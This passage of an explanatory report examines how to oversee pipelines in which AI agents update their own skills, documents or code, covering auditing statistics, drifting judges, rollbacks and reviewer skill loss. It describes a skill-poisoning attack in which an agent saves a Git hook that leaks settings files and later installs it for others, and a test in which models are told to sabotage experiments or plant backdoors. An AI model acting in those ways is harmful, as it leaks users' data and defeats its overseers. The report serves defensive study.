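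An attacker can also plant harmful instructions in an agent's saved procedures, often called *skills*. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to create a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone works on a project's code. This hook sends local settings files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks, and the agent installs one that leaks their settings files.

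The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for updating skills. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into a new session of harmless tasks. Nine of the 21 tasks in each test sequence were malicious, so the results show what a determined attacker could do but don't measure how often unsafe skills are saved in ordinary use.

The proposed remedy uses the history of each skill. A model reads a proposed skill together with a record of its origin, revisions and past results, and marks any unsafe parts. Another model can then delete or narrow those parts but can't add text. When the agent looks for a skill, the system also considers each skill's recorded risk. On one of the agents, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also somewhat reduced success on legitimate tasks. A version that also tested whether each repaired skill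 still worked kept most of that success and reduced harm by 16.0 percentage points. The new sessions contained only 75 tasks in total, so these figures are imprecise.

### A model as an encyclopedia's editor

Grokipedia is a public example of a reference work that a model both writes and edits. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025, with articles written by its language model, Grok. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) describe how readers can propose edits, and Grok accepts or rejects each one with an explanation. They collected 13,116 proposals made between 27 October and 24 November 2025.

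The study compares which pages people tried to edit and how the two encyclopedias present their subjects. It doesn't assess factual accuracy, so it can't show how often Grok approves a false edit or rejects a correct one.

More is known about Grokipedia's sources. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025), since updated with articles collected in September 2026, compared 1,000 Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. Together, the articles contained nearly 600,000 citations. A smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's were to academic work and journalism, and a larger share were to user-generated content and publications by think tanks and campaigning organisations. The study used articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised especially often, so the comparison may not hold for obscure subjects. It also classified sources by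 type, not reliability, and a think-tank report can be more accurate than a newspaper story.

The clearest problem is circular sourcing. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that some Grokipedia articles at launch cited conversations with the Grok chatbot. Such a citation leads the reader to more output from the same model, which may contain the same mistake. If it does, a judge that checks only whether the citation supports the claim would approve the mistaken claim.

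Asking models to rate the finished articles gives weaker evidence. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek rated articles about members of governments for neutrality. Overall, they rated more Grokipedia articles than Wikipedia articles as biased, and Grok found bias in some articles it had generated. The models could all favor Wikipedia's style, perhaps because they trained on it, so their agreement doesn't prove that Wikipedia is more neutral.

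There is also evidence that generated rewriting can preserve much of the original. Hadad and colleagues found that the launch version of Grokipedia mostly kept Wikipedia's account of how people and organisations related to each other, though it praised some American politicians more. But many of its pages were copied unchanged from Wikipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues report that later versions appear to rely less on Wikipedia's text, so the studies of the launch version may overstate how well Grokipedia does without that text.

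### Training on generated text

When a pipeline trains a model on generated text, errors and omissions can become part of the model's weights, where nobody can read or edit them. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues described one result, *model collapse*, in Nature. They trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. The models got worse, and rare material tended to disappear first.

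As a simplified example, suppose 1 document in 1,000 mentions a fact, and the model writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 0.1% chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from the new documents, it can't recover the missing fact. If each model learns only from the previous one's documents, the chance that the fact has disappeared after ten rounds is about 84%.

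Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replying in 2024 to an earlier version of this work, pointed out that developers don't normally throw away their original data. In their experiments, models did not collapse when each round added generated data to all the earlier data. They also analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model. Its error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when new data replaced the old, but never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error after one round when the data accumulated.

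Keeping the originals therefore prevents this kind of runaway decline, but it doesn't make the generated text accurate. If every round adds as much text as the original collection contained, the originals make up only a tenth of the data after nine rounds. False claims that the judge accepted would accumulate too.

Filtering the data with a model might keep out some of those claims. The best results in the survey by Yang and colleagues come from filtering web pages. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, developers had a language model rate pages for educational value and used the ratings to train a faster filter. Models trained on the selected pages scored 12% higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than models trained on unfiltered pages. But people presumably wrote most of those pages, and the developers filtered them once, so the result is weak evidence that a judge could keep a loop accurate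 when the text comes from the model itself.

Zhou's experiment gives reason to doubt that it could, because training on a judge's preferences made wrong answers more convincing. Self-training can also weaken safety. Shao and colleagues tested models that had learned by writing and solving their own coding tasks. The models became gradually less safe on standard tests over 200 training steps. The loop checked whether the solutions worked, so nothing in it reinforced refusing harmful requests.

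### AskALCF and the experts' explanations

AskALCF keeps people in charge of what the system learns. The assistant uses documentation to answer questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second part of the system examines the assistant's answers and looks for the cause of each failure. For example, the documentation may lack the necessary information, or the search may have missed it.

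A list of 28 rules determines the cause, and a language-model judge checks the result. The judge can overrule only seven classes of rule, chosen because it can independently check the evidence behind them. Experts then review diagnoses, correct the wrong ones and explain their corrections in writing. If an expert leaves a case unanswered, the system records it as uncertain instead of assuming the expert agreed.

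A person looks for recurring errors in these explanations and proposes one small change to the rules or to the judge's instructions. Before testing it, they list which cases should improve and which should stay the same. The team accepts the change only if both predictions hold. It accepted three of the twelve proposed changes and rejected the rest.

| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
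| Diagnoses that agreed with the experts | 108 of 150 | 123 of 150 |
| Same measure, on cases not used to design the changes | 35 of 52 | 40 of 52 |
| Production answers that the system could not diagnose | 41.4% of 2,174 | 14.2% of 2,174 |

The improvement on the 52 held-out cases is only five. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another. The process probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. The fall in undiagnosed answers is much larger, but experts labelled only 150 cases, so nobody knows how many of the other new diagnoses are right.

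The team also tested two repairs based on the diagnoses. One changed the assistant's prompt to stop it from asking unnecessary questions. With GPT-5.6, the number of answers that asked a question fell from 68 of 288 to 37, but the number that should have asked one and didn't rose from 17 to 24. Someone has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

The other repair was a new documentation page about AI coding assistants. When the researchers gave the page directly to the model, the share of relevant facts in its answers rose from 7.0% to 20.2%. With an unrelated page of the same size, the share was 6.0%. The test skipped the search step, so the gain for real users would probably be smaller.

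The team found that 76% of the facts missing from search results were already in the documentation. A pipeline that wrote a new page for every missing fact would mostly have produced duplicates, and each duplicate would be another place where an error or outdated instruction could appear.

Three scientists labelled the 150 cases, and a fourth settled disagreements. About two thirds of the cases had a label from only one expert. A person also checked the reference answers for the repair tests, and the owner of the documentation approved the new page. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many hours or how much money this work took. The labelling averaged 50 cases for each accepted change, though the team can reuse the labels to test later changes.

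All these repair tests ran offline. A named owner must approve every change to the live documentation, and no owner had yet approved one written by the system. AskALCF is therefore evidence that experts' explanations can improve a system's diagnoses, but it does not yet show that the whole process works in production or costs less than having people write the documentation.

### Keeping generated text tied to its sources

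A pipeline should store the source of each claim separately from the wording, so that a rewrite can't remove it. The record might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The file server deletes temporary files after 30 days |
| Original source | Operations manual, version 12, section 4 |
| Who wrote the source | Storage team |
| Permitted use | May answer questions, but may not trigger a deletion |
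| Added by | Update 1842 |
| Reused in | Updates 1907 and 2015 |

Ordinary code should copy the record of a claim's source whenever an update reuses the claim. If a later page cites the page that update 1842 changed, the claim's original source is still the manual, and the two pages count as one source. Claims that a model inferred should be labeled as inferred, even if they sound as certain as the rest.

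The last row is important for repairs. If the manual is wrong, reverting update 1842 leaves the error in the two later updates. The record shows which ones to check, though it may miss a claim that a model has reworded or combined with another. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on how well systems can repair what was built on a bad update, or whether the problem returns once learning resumes. Deleting a bad note or page may not remove its effects.

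Human-written originals belong in a separate store that the pipeline can read but not change. The pipeline can then write each new summary from the originals instead of from its last summary, which prevents small losses from building up. The judge should also compare claims with the originals, because the current version may already contain the error. People still need to update the originals, since even an accurate copy of an old manual can be dangerous to follow on a new machine.

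Updates should change individual claims or short passages, as in the method Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested. Wahi's limits are based on how many instructions an edit changes, but a pipeline that maintains text should also count what an edit deletes. For example, it could send a person any update that removes more than 5% of a page's sourced claims. The right limit will depend on the material, and nothing in these studies supports 5% in particular.

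The pipeline has to check important claims against sources that its own output hasn't influenced. Code can reject citations to the pipeline's pages or to chatbot conversations, and a judge can compare a claim with the cited passage. It is harder to confirm that a source on the open web is independent, because the page may have copied the claim from the pipeline without saying so. For medical doses, legal duties or claims about living people, someone who knows the subject should read the original source before the update merges.

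## Monitoring and auditing updates after they merge

A gate will let some defective updates through, and each of them can do harm until someone finds it. Suppose a pipeline merges 200 updates a day, 1% of them are defective, and people discover a defect 14 days after it merges on average. Two defects enter the live version each day and stay for 14 days, so at any moment it contains

200 × 0.01 × 14 = 28 undiscovered defects.

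Halving either the defect rate or the time to discovery would reduce this number to 14. If the judge weakens and the defect rate rises to 3%, the number climbs towards 84 over the following weeks, and for much of that time the team may see little sign of trouble. The calculation leaves out defects that nobody finds. If those make up a tenth of the total, the live version gains a permanent defect every five days.

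### Signals that something got through

The delays in this table are rough and depend on the product.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's acceptance rate rises | within days | whether updates got better or only more convincing |
| Engineers roll back a release | minutes to days | faults that cause no visible failure |
| A production incident occurs | when real use triggers the fault | false text, quiet data leaks, duplicated code |
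| Users complain | days to months | problems that users can't see or don't report |
| Someone merges a follow-up fix | weeks | defects that nobody has noticed |
| Someone reverts the update | weeks to months | defects that people repair in place |
| An auditor disagrees with the judge | when the auditor reads the update | everything outside the sample |

Reverts are easy to count, but collecting the data takes time. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. A pipeline that merges 200 updates a day would merge another 18,000 before it had 90 days of data on the first day's updates. Revert rates also conflict with other measures. People reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human-written ones, yet the files Codex had changed received slightly more follow-up commits. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverts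 as a main measure, because people also undo changes when they redesign something.

Tracking follow-up fixes can reveal some problems that counting reverts would miss. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Rahman and Shihab in which developers changed agent-written code less often than human-written code, but more often to correct it. A team that counted all later changes would conclude that the agents' code was better, but might conclude the opposite if it counted only corrections. In another study, cited in *Will It Survive?* (2026), a fix followed 3.68% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, a higher share than for human pull requests.

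Some faults show up only under real use. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that technology leaders surveyed by New Relic rated AI-written code higher than their own staff's code at review, while production incidents rose. New Relic sells monitoring software and the article gives no sample size, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The article still gives useful examples of what to monitor. Rising error rates between two services suggest that an update broke the connection between them, and odd login patterns suggest a security fault.

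The acceptance rate is the fastest signal. In the earlier drift example, it rose from 88.5% to 94.5%. With about 226 proposals a day, ordinary variation is around two percentage points, so a sudden six-point rise would stand out within a few days. A gradual rise would stand out only if the team compared each week with a fixed starting period as well as with the week before. Since the writer may have improved, a rise alone justifies auditing more updates but not stopping the pipeline.

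### How many updates to audit

All these signals except the auditor's depend either on a defect causing trouble or on the judge's own verdicts. In a *sampling audit*, people inspect a random sample of updates that merged without review, whether or not anyone has complained.

The arithmetic is the same as for Vercel's record of no reverts. If a share p of merged updates is defective, the probability that n randomly chosen updates are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, that probability falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a team that finds no defects in 100 randomly chosen updates can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 3%. When a sample of n updates has no defects, the 95% upper limit on the defect rate is roughly 3/n.

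| Updates audited | 95% upper bound if none is defective | 95% upper bound if one is defective |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

In the pipeline with a 1% defect rate, an audit of 100 updates would find no defects 37% of the time, and an audit of 600 would find none about 0.2% of the time. But at 20 audits a day, auditing 600 updates takes a month, and the model or its prompts may change in that time. The bound on the defect rate would then describe an average over the old and new versions.

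The bounds assume that auditors notice every defect. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 100 limits the true rate to about 6%. The bounds also assume that the team fixed the sample size in advance. A team that recalculates the bound every day and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) avoids this by using a *confidence sequence* to decide when to stop. This is a range that remains valid however often the team recalculates it, though it is wider than one designed for a fixed sample size.

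Auditors need to select updates at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes what the labels establish from what the sampling method adds. If auditors check 600 of 6,000 updates and find no defects, the labels alone prove only that at least 600 are sound, and the other 5,400 could all be defective. The 0.5% upper bound on the defect rate is justified only if every update had the same chance of selection, so it doesn't apply when auditors pick updates that look interesting or quick to read.

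An audit of this kind measures the defect rate but removes few defects. If auditors read a tenth of the merges within a day and catch every defect they see, the number of undiscovered defects falls only from 28 to about 25. Guaranteeing a low defect rate takes far more work. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), the baseline method checks a random 95% of a stream of decisions to keep errors below 5%. The paper's own methods use the AI's confidence to choose which decisions to check.

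### Sampling risky groups more heavily

When defects are rare, auditors who check a simple random sample spend most of their time on sound items and learn little. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the items into groups and sampling more heavily from those where errors are likely.

Suppose a pipeline merges 6,000 updates in a month. A thousand of them change prompts or stored instructions, and 4% of these are defective. The other 5,000 are routine, and 0.4% of them are defective, so the overall defect rate is 1%. The auditors have time to check 500 updates.

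| Division of the 500 audits | Defects found, on average | Typical error in the estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (about 83 risky, 417 routine) | 5 | 0.44 points |
| 250 risky, 250 routine | 11 | 0.39 points |
| 450 risky, 50 routine | 18 | 0.76 points |

An even split finds twice as many defects as a random sample and gives a slightly better estimate. But the team has to reweight the results. Eleven defects in 500 audits is 2.2%, more than double the true rate, because risky updates make up half of the sample and only a sixth of the merges. The correct estimate weights each group's rate by its share of merges:

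(1/6 × 4%) + (5/6 × 0.4%) = 1%

Auditing mostly risky updates finds the most defects but makes the overall estimate much less precise, since 50 routine updates are too few to represent 5,000. The estimate is most precise when the number of audits in each group is proportional to the group's size times √(e(1 − e)), where e is the group's expected defect rate. Here, that means auditing about 190 risky updates and 310 routine ones.

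The expected rates may be wrong, especially for kinds of updates that nobody has thought to worry about. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* therefore combines priority sampling with sampling in proportion to group size, so that supposedly safe groups still get regular checks.

### Hiding the verdict and sampling rejected updates

An auditor who knows that the judge gave an update 9 out of 10 may read it less carefully, or may find a real problem and doubt it. The auditor should receive the original request, the update and the relevant context, but not the judge's score or reasons. After recording a decision, the auditor sees the judge's reasons, which may help to explain a disagreement.

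Besides removing the judge's score, the team has to mix rejected updates into the sample. If the sample contains only merged updates, the auditor knows that the judge accepted all of them. The team should also name the auditor in the record, so that the auditor feels accountable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

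Measuring the judge also requires auditing the updates it rejects. In the running example, the judge accepts 885 of 1,000 updates, and 30 of those are defective, so an audit of merged updates would find a defect rate of about 3.4%. If 70 of the 115 rejected updates are defective, the judge accepts 30% of defective updates. If only three are, it accepts 91%, and the low defect rate is mostly due to the writer. An audit of merged updates alone could not distinguish these cases. Auditing the rejected updates also shows how many good updates the pipeline is losing.

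### Combining many judge scores with few human labels

The earlier method for correcting a judge's acceptance rate relies on the judge's old error rates, which are no longer correct after drift. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses a recent random sample instead. People label the sample, and the team subtracts the share they found good from the judge's acceptance rate on the same sample. The team then subtracts that difference from the judge's acceptance rate on the unlabelled updates.

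After drift, the judge accepts 94.5% of the pipeline's updates, and 90% are good. Suppose people label 400 recent updates and find that 360 (90%) are good. The judge had accepted 378 of them (94.5%), so its acceptance rate was 4.5 points too high. Subtracting this from the acceptance rate for all updates gives an estimate of 94.5% − 4.5% = 90%. The correction based on old error rates gave 99%.

This works only if an update's chance of getting a human label does not depend on its quality or on the judge's verdict, or if the team knows the different chances and reweights for them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare PPI with several related methods under the simpler condition. One of the best is a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the judge's scores get:

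estimate = share good in the labelled sample + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on unlabelled updates − its acceptance rate on labelled ones)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate is close to the share of labelled updates that people found good.

In the running example, if the judge has scored many thousands of updates, PPI++ initially makes 400 human labels as informative as about 640. After drift, they are only as informative as about 402. Plain PPI, which always gives the judge full weight, would by then be less precise than using the human labels alone.

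Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons. For some combinations of judge and chatbots, the 90% range from raw judge scores never contained the true value. PPI++ ranges contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the older correction. But the usual formula gives ranges of about 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so these rather weak judges added no precision.

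A change of writing model also requires new labels. In a case study in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another on biology questions, but the judge was much worse at assessing one model's answers than the other's. A correction that used labels from only one model estimated that the better model was 33 points less accurate, with a 95% range that excluded zero. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ identified the better one but put the difference at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

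### What recalibrating a drifting judge achieves

A team can use recent human labels to check whether the judge still agrees with people, and to recalibrate it if it doesn't. Kleinkop and colleagues tested how well this works on online-shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judge rated 500 chatbot turns in sequence. To cause drift, the researchers ordered the turns so that the mix of human ratings changed abruptly after the 214th.

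The PromptOps system rewrote the judge's prompt after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 turns, using the human ratings available by then. The table shows how far the judge's ratings were from the human ratings, in points on the five-point scale. It covers three of the twelve combinations of judge and method on one of three types of stream. Each figure is the median of three runs.

| Judge and method | Turns 164–214, before the change | Turns 215–265, just after it | Turns 266–417, after one recalibration | Turns 418–500, after another |
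|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, rewriting the scoring guide | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, revising the prompt and then choosing examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4, adding rules and examples | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

By the end, all twelve combinations again did better than the original prompt, but most by less than before the change. Part of the loss came from the earlier tuning, which had probably made the prompts too specialised for the earlier mix. The published percentages imply that the original prompt's error with GPT-5.4-nano fell from over 0.8 to about 0.6 when the mix changed, while both tuned prompts in the table got worse. With Gemma 4, the original prompt's error hardly changed, while the tuned prompt's rose from 0.35 to 0.58.

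The first recalibration after a change sometimes increased the error. On another type of stream, the error of the method that rewrites the scoring guide rose from 0.36 to 1.10 after the change, then to 1.33 after the next recalibration, more than twice the original prompt's error. It fell to 0.44 only after the last recalibration. By default, PromptOps tests candidate prompts on records from the previous round, so the recalibration after turn 265 relied on turns 96 to 163, all from before the change. That may explain the failure, and a team can avoid the problem by setting aside some labels from after a change to test the new prompt.

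In a small comparison, recalibrating sooner lowered the error. When the researchers triggered a rewrite of the scoring guide each time the average error over 20 turns reached 0.4, the overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. A slower trigger, based on an average error of 0.6 over 50 turns, gave 0.56.

Token use varied widely. In separate runs without an abrupt change, the method that adds rules and examples used about 18.7 million tokens with Gemma 4, or around 37,000 per turn. A larger version used 26.3 million and did no better. The human labor needed is likely to matter more. Kleinkop and colleagues assumed that an accurate human rating was available immediately for every turn. At 20 audits a day, a pipeline would need 25 days to collect 500 labels, and even the fast trigger, which needs 20 labels, would wait a day.

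### Planting defects to test the whole system

A team can test whether the rest of the system would catch defects the judge misses by planting known defects and recording where each one is caught. Measuring the judge alone doesn't show this. A canary case is narrower and only detects whether an agent has seen the answers.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of test for companies that use AI to develop AI. The test involves instructing a model to sabotage an experiment, insert a backdoor into the code or manipulate an evaluation, then reporting the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight detects, overall and by type of task. The paper gives no detection rates, and it warns that such a test can't show how often a model would attempt sabotage without instructions.

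Past defects are a good source of defects to plant in an update pipeline. Suppose the team plants 50, with the strong tests and weakened judge from earlier. The tests stop 30 and the judge rejects 2 of the remaining 20, so 18 pass the gate. A random audit of a tenth of merges catches about 2 of those, leaving about 16 that can be found only through incidents, complaints or luck. With only 50 planted defects, the 95% range for the share that passes the gate is about 24% to 50%.

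The planted updates should go through a copy of the pipeline that can't release anything, as Chan and colleagues recommend, although a copy is less realistic. To test the auditors, the team can slip some of these updates into their ordinary sample and keep the list where neither the auditors nor the pipeline can read it. This test also measures the share of defects that auditors miss, which is needed to calculate the sampling bounds. Planted updates must stay out of the agents' notes and training data, or later updates may copy the faults.

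An audit that catches planted defects can still miss other kinds. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) likewise points out that when an audit using generated cases finds no failure, it has covered only the cases its generator tends to produce.

### Asking who should have caught a defect

Real defects provide the same information if the team records enough about them. Chan and colleagues suggest taking random samples of AI-generated work, such as pull requests and data analyses. For each item, the company records what kind of human review it received and how much AI helped with it. The company also records any defects, their severity and whether people found them during review, before release or after release. It then reports the share of defective items and the time to discovery for each level of severity.

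A pipeline's owners can add a question about each defect: who had the evidence needed to catch it when the update merged?

| What the team finds | Who should have caught it | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The fault was visible in the text the judge read | the judge | add the case to its labelled set and check the criteria |
| The fault appeared only when the update ran | a test | add the test and run it on older updates |
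| Finding the fault took unwritten knowledge of the product | a person | send that kind of update to human review |
| A person approved the update without comment | the human reviewer | check the reviewer's workload and what information they had |
| Nobody could have known before release | monitoring | add an alarm that shortens discovery |

In a retrospective, the team should work from a saved copy of what each reviewer could see at the time, since almost any fault looks obvious afterwards. Chan and colleagues consider retrospectives the most demanding of their measures of oversight. They also warn that existing checks may be better at finding human mistakes than AI mistakes, so a low count of AI defects can reflect poor detection. Bodkin and colleagues object that the results arrive late and come with no threshold at which a company must act.

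### When to stop, and what to stop

A team can set its own thresholds before it sees the results, as Vercel did, but they have to be tight enough to catch a meaningful rise in defects. Suppose the normal defect rate is 1% and the team pauses auto-merge if a block of 100 audited updates contains four or more defects.

| True defect rate | Chance of a pause, per 100 audits |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 14% |
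| 5% | 74% |

This rule rarely stops a healthy pipeline and usually catches a serious failure, but it often misses a doubling of the defect rate. A second rule that pauses at 12 defects in 600 audits would catch a doubling a little over half the time, but would stop a healthy pipeline about 2% of the time. Some defects, such as a leaked password or an update that weakened its own gate, should trigger a pause even if they occur only once.

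Often the team can pause one source of updates and leave the rest running. Suppose ten agents each merge 20 updates a day. Nine have a defect rate of 0.5%, and one has a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%, or two defects a day, and that one agent produces 1.1 of them. Pausing it cuts defects by more than half but merges by only a tenth. To identify which source to pause, the pipeline has to record which agent, model version and prompt produced each update, much as Meta tracks each runbook over 60 days. Comparisons between agents should also adjust for the size of their updates. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that differences between agents in the number of code-quality issues largely disappeared after adjusting for the amount of code changed.

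If the judge has accepted the same kind of defect from several agents, the fault is probably in the gate, and pausing one agent won't help. The team should stop auto-merge for every update the gate handles and have a person review any accepted updates still waiting to merge, because they passed the same gate.

### Undoing a bad update

Pausing the pipeline stops new defects but leaves the old ones in place, and they get harder to remove as other updates build on them. The pipeline in the example merges 2,800 more updates in the 14 days before the defect is discovered. Suppose each of these has a 0.5% chance of building on the defective update, for example by calling its function or repeating its claim. The chance that none of them does is 37% after one day (0.995²⁰⁰) and 5% after three. After 14 days, about 14 updates depend on it directly, and others may depend on those.

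Once other updates depend on a faulty one, reverting only the original may break sound updates or leave copies of the fault behind. The team first has to limit the harm, such as by switching off the affected feature or marking a false page as unreliable. It can then use its records to find the dependent updates and decide whether to revert them too or repair the fault in place. Either way, the result is an untested combination, so it has to pass the full set of checks before release. If the gate itself was at fault, a person should approve the result.

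Restoring a whole saved version is quicker, but it discards every good update made since. With 200 merges a day and 1% defective, going back 14 days would remove about 28 defects and 2,772 sound updates. Restoring is therefore realistic in the first hours but very wasteful after two weeks. Bodkin and colleagues point out that if the flaw has reached a trained model, repairing it requires retraining, and it may not be detectable at all.

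Some effects of an update remain after any rollback. Restoring an agent's old instructions does not recall the emails it sent or recover the data it deleted. If an update could cause such effects, the team can release it to a small share of users first and wait for the faster signals before extending the release. The team should also practise and time rollbacks on a copy of the system, including the rollback of an update that later updates build on.

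## Keeping people able to understand and stop the pipeline

Alarms and rollbacks help only if someone notices the problem, has the authority to stop the merges, and understands the system well enough to repair it. Requiring a person to approve every update doesn't ensure that anyone has this understanding, because people can approve updates without learning what is in them.

### Why a human approver may add nothing

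*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Approval work encourages this. If a reviewer reviews 20 updates a day and 1% of them are defective, they will see about one defect per working week. For every other update, approving without reading gives the same result as reading carefully and takes far less time.

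A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of 20 updates a day needs five hours. If agents raise the number to 60, careful reading would take 15 hours a day, so the reviewer has to skim even if they don't trust the judge.

Before Vercel let low-risk changes skip review, people approved over half of its pull requests without comment and 18% in under five minutes, according to Phamous and colleagues. Five minutes may be plenty for a change of colour, so these figures don't show how many reviews were worthless. The rollback mentioned earlier is more worrying, because the reviewer had approved a change to the code that redirects visitors from one address to another despite the classifier's warning. It is only one case, but a warning isn't enough if the reviewer can't see what is wrong.

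People check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision, but they also need the skill to find faults. Bodkin and colleagues cite Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee because the people in charge lose skills they no longer practise.

### Learning less when a model does the work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether help from a model stops developers from learning. They gave 52 regular Python programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI help.

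The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. This is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is the skill people need to work out why a pipeline broke.

The assistant did not save significant time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

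Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
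| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested or more able to begin with. The groups were also tiny, and the experiment measured how much people learned about something new in one session, not whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which need less input from the user, but they didn't test any.

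Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

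Help from a model doesn't always reduce learning, but handing over the whole task probably does. With a self-merging pipeline, people hand over even more, because they may neither write nor read the update.

### Fewer comments per line in AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining human attention in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

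| | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate, no detected AI use | nearly 80% | nearly 80% |
| Review rate, detected AI use | no cases | typically about 8 points lower |
| Review rate, high-volume accounts | about 50% | below 30% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, detected AI use | no cases | 1.4 |

The high-volume accounts are the 42 that merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter of the study. Bodkin and colleagues call these accounts "fleet operators" and treat them as automated, but selected them by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote the changes. Some may, for example, run simple scripts that update version numbers. The review rate for these accounts was higher in repositories that were active throughout the study, with a quarterly median of 40%, so part of the apparent fall comes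 from new repositories entering the sample.

The growth of these accounts may matter more than their review rate. Their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, or from about 2,400 to 22,000 a quarter. At the review rates in the table, the number merged without human review rose from about 1,200 to at least 15,000, although the later sample also has more than twice as many active repositories.

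The 8-point gap between AI-assisted and other pull requests disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors, so it seems to come from repositories that merge many changes per contributor. The method also detects AI use only if a tool leaves a trace, such as a label on the change, so some pull requests in the "no detected AI use" group must be AI-written.

Comments per line may have fallen because there was more code to review, not because reviewers paid less attention to each change. Two comments on a 1,000-line change are half the rate of two comments on a 500-line change, even if the reviewer was equally attentive to both. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in 2026 than in 2024, and the line counts include generated files. The figures fit what He and colleagues found at one company, where the median reviewer kept writing about the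 same number of comments while the amount of code grew. Each line now gets less human discussion, but the data don't measure how well anyone understands the code.

### Comprehension audits

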